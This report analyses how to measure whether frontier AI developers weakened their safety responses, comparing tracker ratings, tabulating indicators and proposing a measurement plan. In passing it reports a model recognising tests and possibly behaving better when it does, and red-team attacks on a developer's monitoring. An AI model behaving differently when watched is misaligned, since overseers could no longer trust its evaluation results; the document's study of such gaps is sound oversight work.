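| xAI | 5 | 5 | 4 |

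SaferAI ranked Meta above Google DeepMind, while the other two trackers ranked Google DeepMind higher. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on written commitments. Meta's framework was more explicit about how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and about monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. The other trackers also counted research and published test results, where Google DeepMind was far ahead.

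The numbers largely support this explanation. Google DeepMind led Meta by about 16 points on AI Lab Watch, and roughly 70% of that lead came from risk assessment and safety research. SaferAI's framework scores don't count tests a company has run or papers it has published. They put the two companies only 2 points apart in July 2025 and 1 point apart in the later paper. Both gaps are within SaferAI's likely error, so it is more accurate to call the companies level on promises than to say Meta was ahead.

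FLI's grades showed the same pattern at first. In July 2025, FLI gave both Google DeepMind and Meta a D+ for their safety frameworks, even though Google DeepMind was well ahead overall. Google DeepMind then published version 3.0 of its framework, which lost marks on several of SaferAI's criteria. But by December, FLI had raised Google DeepMind to a C+ and left Meta at D+. So the two trackers can disagree even when both are grading only the frameworks. FLI's reviewers use SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but a reviewer who values coverage of many dangers may forgive some vague wording.

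The trackers are also less independent than they look, because FLI draws on the other two and all three depend heavily on what companies publish. All three ranked Anthropic first, but that is weaker evidence than the same result from three separate investigations would be.

SaferAI gave Meta 50% for its policy on stopping development, but AI Lab Watch gave it 1% for risk assessment and 0% for misuse prevention. This gap doesn't show that Meta broke its word, because a promise to act at a threshold requires few safeguards until a model reaches it, and some of Meta's work may not have been public. A year later, the Future of Life Institute reported that Meta had conducted more internal and external evaluations, so its practice may have been catching up with its promise.

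xAI is a clearer case of a promise that overstated the practice. SaferAI gave its framework 75% for committing to tell the public about its risk assessments, but its system card for Grok 4 came six weeks late. SaferAI also notes that Grok 4's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, which came out the month after the model, no longer contained those thresholds. The overall SaferAI score fell by 2 points. An analyst who set the framework's revision beside the model's test results would have found a threshold that disappeared after a model had passed it.

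Google DeepMind had the opposite pattern in 2025, with more visible testing and research than its cautious wording required. Users of its models benefit from that work whether or not the company promised it. But if Google DeepMind later did less without breaking a promise, a tracker of promises would record no change.

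## Combine the indicators and test other explanations

A company can promise less while doing more, and an overall grade would hide both changes, so the table below shows the indicators separately. Each cell compares the latest public evidence with that from the summer of 2025, when the leading companies had begun to report threshold crossings. A cell has two marks if parts of the indicator moved in opposite directions.

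| Developer | Promise: framework text | Practice: safeguards | Practice: time for outside testing | Practice: depth of outside testing | Account: system cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weaker: general pause promise dropped | Stronger: wider filters, tighter access | Stronger for METR, weaker for AISI | Stronger: METR staff inside the company | Unknown: latest cards only partly scored |
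| OpenAI | Unchanged, at least to August 2026 | Unknown: GPT-5.3-Codex disputed | Unknown: few recent times published | Stronger: METR attacked its monitoring | Unknown: latest cards not scored |
| Google DeepMind | Weaker in version 3.0, stronger in 3.1 | Unknown: filters barely described | Unknown: nothing published since 2024 | Stronger: joined METR's exercise | Weaker: Deep Think evaluations unpublished |
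| Meta | Weaker on release, stronger elsewhere | Unknown: no crossing listed | Unknown | Stronger: joined METR's exercise | Unknown: not scored |
| xAI | Weaker: honesty limit deleted | Unknown: filters not explained | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown: latest cards not scored |

Thirteen of the 25 cells are unknown, none of them in the promise column. Public debate about weakening therefore relies heavily on the promises.

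Zhu, following the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, asks whether a set of indicators covers the whole concept it is meant to measure. The indicators in the table don't, because they leave out security, which is also part of a response to a crossing. Almost every entry in a security column would be unknown.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option to slow or pause development, but these statements should not change any cell. No capability threshold triggers such a pause, so it does not belong in the promise column. The Future of Life Institute also points out that these calls depend on several companies in several countries stopping together, and that no company has committed to going first.

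### Why an average would hide the answer

Suppose an analyst scores each "stronger" as 1, each "weaker" as −1 and everything else that is known as 0, then averages the known cells. Anthropic gets

$$\frac{-1 + 1 + 0 + 1}{4} = 0.25,$$

while OpenAI and Meta each get

$$\frac{0 + 1}{2} = 0.5.$$

OpenAI and Meta score better because outsiders know less about them. Counting unknown cells as 0 would not solve the problem, because a company could then move a bad score closer to 0 by publishing less.

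Anthropic's 0.25 also doesn't show that the company broadened its filters but dropped its promise to pause. These changes don't cancel out, because the filters protect its current models, while outsiders could use the promise to predict what Anthropic would do when a model next crossed a threshold.

A better method is to answer three questions for each developer and each danger. Did the company do less than at its last comparable crossing? Do its commitments now require less at the next one? Is it harder than before for outsiders to check the first answer? If the answers differ, the verdict should state all three. If it is unknown what the company did, a weaker promise supports the conclusion that it is obliged to do less, but not that it has done less.

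### Agreement between trackers

All three trackers ranked Anthropic first in 2025, but FLI uses evidence from the other two, and all three are based largely on the same company documents.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If $n$ trackers are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent trackers. With three trackers and a correlation of 0.5, that is $3/2 = 1.5$. The correlation is invented, because nobody has measured it, but for trackers that share evidence it is unlikely to be near zero.

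Trackers that rely on the same evidence can also repeat the same mistake. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 evidence sheet on GPT-5 lists Microsoft's red team among the external testers, alongside the British and American government institutes. Chen notes that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so not an independent third party. A reviewer who accepted the list without checking it would have counted one independent tester too many. In a more serious case, METR found that Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research, so trackers relying on that report would have agreed with one another and been wrong.

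Research on company ratings can help explain why trackers disagree. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2019) attributes 56% of the divergence between companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to agencies measuring the same thing differently, 38% to covering different things and only 6% to weights. If AI trackers are similar, arguing about the weights in a combined index is a poor use of time. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree about Meta largely because they cover different things, so both can be right.

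The same study found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall view of a company influenced its scores in specific categories. FLI's index could have this problem too. Anthropic led five of the six domains in July 2026, perhaps because it is better at most things or because reviewers who think well of it grade it generously throughout. FLI could test this by giving each domain to different reviewers.

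Graders may also become stricter or gloomier together. Political scientists have had a similar dispute over whether democracy is declining worldwide or the experts who score it have become pessimistic. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 experts who score countries for V-Dem, a large project that measures democracy. It asked a random half about the global trend before asking about their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, this half rated their country's trend at 0.31 on average, against 0.35 for the other half, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rated the trend in local restaurant quality 0.08 lower, which was probably not chance. Gloom seems to have affected their ratings of restaurants more clearly than their ratings of democracy.

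That is mildly reassuring about expert grades, but FLI could not usefully repeat the experiment on its own panel. The margin of error on the democracy result was about 0.065 either way. With seven people and the same spread of answers, it would be

$$0.065 \times \sqrt{\frac{334}{7}} \approx 0.45,$$

nearly half the scale. Slipping old grading sheets in among the new ones would be a more practical check. FLI has a particular reason to try it, because its 2026 sheets set out more of the companies' legal duties than before, and reviewers may give less credit for something the law already requires.

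### Rival explanations

An observation helps to decide between weakening and another explanation only if the two predict different things. Zhu uses this kind of test to compare two explanations for omissions from changelogs. If the people who write changelogs miss some edits by accident, they should omit gains and losses equally often, but if companies present their conduct as better than it is, they should omit losses more often. Developers omitted losses more often, which fits the second explanation better but does not prove intent.

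The most defensible alternative explanation is that developers revise their rules because they have learned. The first frameworks were guesses, some of them bad. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates problems that science has not settled from those where the right practice is agreed but companies have not carried it out. Learning is a plausible reason to revise a rule on the first kind of problem, but a poor reason to retreat on the second. Stelling and colleagues give a rough guide to which kind a problem is. On risk governance, a framework combining the best existing provisions would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so good examples exist and most companies have not adopted them. On risk analysis, the combined framework would score only 28%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

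What replaces the old rule helps distinguish learning from other explanations for the change. A company that has learned its threshold was badly set should be able to write a better one and show that it would have classified past models more accurately. Zhu found 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds, and a recurring pattern was the removal of a number. A company may have good reason to drop a bad number, but learning doesn't explain why it would put nothing checkable in its place.

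If companies are instead acting out of legal caution, they should soften their wording without changing their practice, mostly in documents that can lead to a fine. The softening should also increase once fines are possible. Across the twelve revisions Zhu traced, weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards. The share didn't rise, but companies could see the law coming and may have softened their texts early. Anthropic offers a better test because it has one policy for regulators and another that is voluntary. If fear of fines is the reason, the regulatory policy should soften more than the voluntary one. Outsiders can't currently check this because earlier versions of the regulatory policy are no longer available.

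New duties can instead make a company look as if it is trying harder. Six companies that signed an accord with the White House (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outside scrutiny should therefore rise at all six at about the same time. The analyst should count as a company's own effort only what exceeds the accord or came before it. If Anthropic hired an auditor and then ended METR's access, a count of outside reviewers would show no change, even though the company had replaced voluntary scrutiny with scrutiny it agreed to under government pressure.

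If tests became shorter because releases became smaller, they should lengthen again at the next large increase in capability. The analyst should therefore compare large increases only with each other, using a cut-off chosen beforehand. Small increases also add up, so the analyst should track the total change since the last full round of testing. A company has weakened its response if it never tests fully because no single increase is large enough.

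Tests can become less informative when models saturate them or learn to recognise them. If a developer still claims that its model is below the threshold after a capability test is saturated, and has less evidence than before, it has weakened its response. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use even when it did not say so. Such recognition mainly undermines reassuring results, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A developer that uses test recognition to dismiss an alarming result but still relies on reassuring ones is applying the explanation inconsistently.

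Finally, companies may write their commitments to earn high ratings. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for reputation. In their ratings, companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. These companies may have good ideas, but they may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

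When a company writes its framework to score well with graders, it usually hides weakening, because the wording improves while the practice stays the same or declines. A sign of this is that scores rise on published criteria without a matching rise on practices that no tracker grades. Writing for graders can also create a false decline. If a company inflated its first framework to impress people and later cut it back to match what it was doing, its promise would have weakened without any change in practice.

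### How little a handful of crossings can prove

Suppose an analyst compares each crossing with the same developer's previous crossing of the same threshold, and marks the response as weaker or stronger. Suppose also that the comparisons are independent and that, without any trend, the two results are equally likely. The chance that all $n$ comparisons come out weaker is then

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

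which is 12.5% for three comparisons and about 3% for five. With fewer than five, even a perfect run of weaker responses would not meet the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance.

There are fewer than five so far. The two closest comparisons are both Anthropic's: Opus 4 with Fable 5, where the filters became broader, and Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, where the biological safeguards stayed the same. Neither shows weaker filters, but this is poor evidence that weakening is rare. If developers weakened their filters at 78% of crossings, two comparisons in a row without a weakening would still occur

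$$(1 - 0.78)^2 \approx 5\%$$

of the time.

Two more years may not produce enough cases either. If developers really respond more weakly at 70% of repeat crossings, an analyst with 20 comparisons would have only about a 42% chance of finding the 15 or more weaker responses needed to meet the 5% standard. The analyst would need about 40 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the trend.

These figures are optimistic because the comparisons are not independent. Models released a few months apart by one company often share filters, staff and policy, so five of them may provide little more evidence than one. Pooling companies would give a larger but less consistent sample. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that companies' thresholds are often incomparable or impossible to audit, partly because companies rely on private tests. A "weaker" response at one company's threshold may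 therefore mean something different at another's.

For the next few years, close study of individual cases will be more useful than a trend line. A document showing that a company removed a filter is good evidence about that company, however small the sample, but it is not evidence about the industry as a whole.

### The verdict under each standard

The fixed and danger-adjusted standards often lead to different verdicts on the same response.

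| Part of the response | Fixed standard | Danger-adjusted standard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters for known weapons, Opus 4 to Fable 5 | Stronger | Unknown without the share of attacks that got through each time |
| Anthropic's protection of model weights | Unknown | Weaker if unchanged, since stolen weights would now help stronger attackers |
| AISI's testing time with Anthropic, Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Weaker | Weaker |
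| METR's testing time with Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | Stronger | Unknown: longer access, but harder models to test |
| OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical | Unchanged | Weaker: Astra neared the threshold while the framework still lacked the safeguards for it |

Outside measurements show that the danger has grown. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and, in 2025, tasks that usually require over ten years of experience. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. But we can't tell from these figures how much stronger a developer's response should be. An eightfold rise in success on a test does not mean eight times as much expected harm, because harm also depends on who has access, what else attackers need and how well their targets defend themselves.

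No row is marked "stronger" in the right-hand column, partly because that mark requires a company to show that its safeguards improved faster than the danger grew. Outsiders rarely have estimates of either rate, so the absence of the mark doesn't prove decline. The results are best read as mixed under the fixed standard. Under the danger-adjusted standard, some are clearly worrying and none is clearly reassuring.

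### A measurement plan for 2027 and 2028

The baseline should be in place before 31 December 2026, the accord's deadline for hiring auditors. After that it will be harder to separate what companies chose to do from what they had agreed to do. A research group could publish the rules below with that baseline and state in advance which results would count as evidence for or against weakening.

| Indicator | Rule | Counts as weakening | Counts against weakening |
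|---|---|---|---|
| Framework text | Trace every commitment on what a test result obliges the company to do | A commitment loses force and no addition does the same job | Strengthenings outnumber weakenings at three or more of the five developers |
| Safeguards | Compare each crossing with the last one at the same threshold | A safeguard disappears or covers less, without an equal replacement | All safeguards stay or improve at every repeat crossing, including security |
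| Testing time | Same developer and tester, large steps only, in business days | The window shrinks and the tester can't reach a conclusion | Windows reach 20 business days |
| Depth of testing | Score access, independence and publication rights for each danger | A tester loses access or rights | Testers of weapons risks gain the access METR has |
| System cards | Two coders score each item, in the card and in everything published by release | Useful detail disappears from both | Companies state beforehand which results would change their decision |

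The cut-offs are matters of judgement, but the group should fix them before seeing the results. Every six months, it should publish each cell separately, allowing "unknown" as a result.

**Coders.** People should do the coding, because language models have done nearly all the independent checking of framework changes so far. They will also need a larger sample than Zhu's check used. Only 33 of its fifty commitments tested agreement on how fully a company had announced a change, and for one of the two models the plausible range of that agreement ran from 0.30 to 0.82. To halve that range, coders would need about four times as many cases, or

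$$4 \times 33 = 132.$$

They should also receive each pair of texts labelled A and B, without dates or version numbers, so that someone who expects weakening doesn't know which answer would support it.

The group should save every framework, system card and risk report, along with its hash, on the day it appears. Zhu had to recover fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three other known versions. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, already logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, so the group could use its log to tell when to save a new copy.

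Some scoring rules will turn out to be bad. When the group changes one, it should apply the new rule to all the old documents and publish both sets of scores for at least one edition, so that readers can see whether an apparent trend exists only under one rule. The group should put documents from 2023 and 2024 through the same process, so that the series covers the promises companies made before any of them had reported crossing a threshold.

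**Gaming.** Fixed rules make results comparable, but companies can also see what to aim at. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings for a similar reason, arguing that it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. One compromise is to make most indicators public but keep a few secret until the end of 2028. The group could choose five extra indicators, for example, and publish only a hash of the list now. Companies could not tailor what they write to indicators they had not seen, and once the list was revealed, readers could use the hash to verify that the group had not picked them afterwards. If a company improved on the public indicators but not on the secret ones, gaming would be a likely explanation.

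**Changes in the law.** The group should mark the date of each new legal duty and note the change wherever a trend spans that date. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a federal system for testing advanced models. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a release, so release dates would no longer show how long a company chose to wait. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in early 2027, the plan would have only a few months of data under the new rules.

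Security needs a separate arrangement, because companies can't publish much about how they protect their models without helping thieves. Every six months, the auditors hired under the accord could answer yes or no to whether the company has kept every control it reported at its first crossing or replaced it with something at least as strong. That answer would reveal little to an attacker. If no auditor will give one, the group should leave security as "unknown" and not conclude in 2028 that responses as a whole have held steady.
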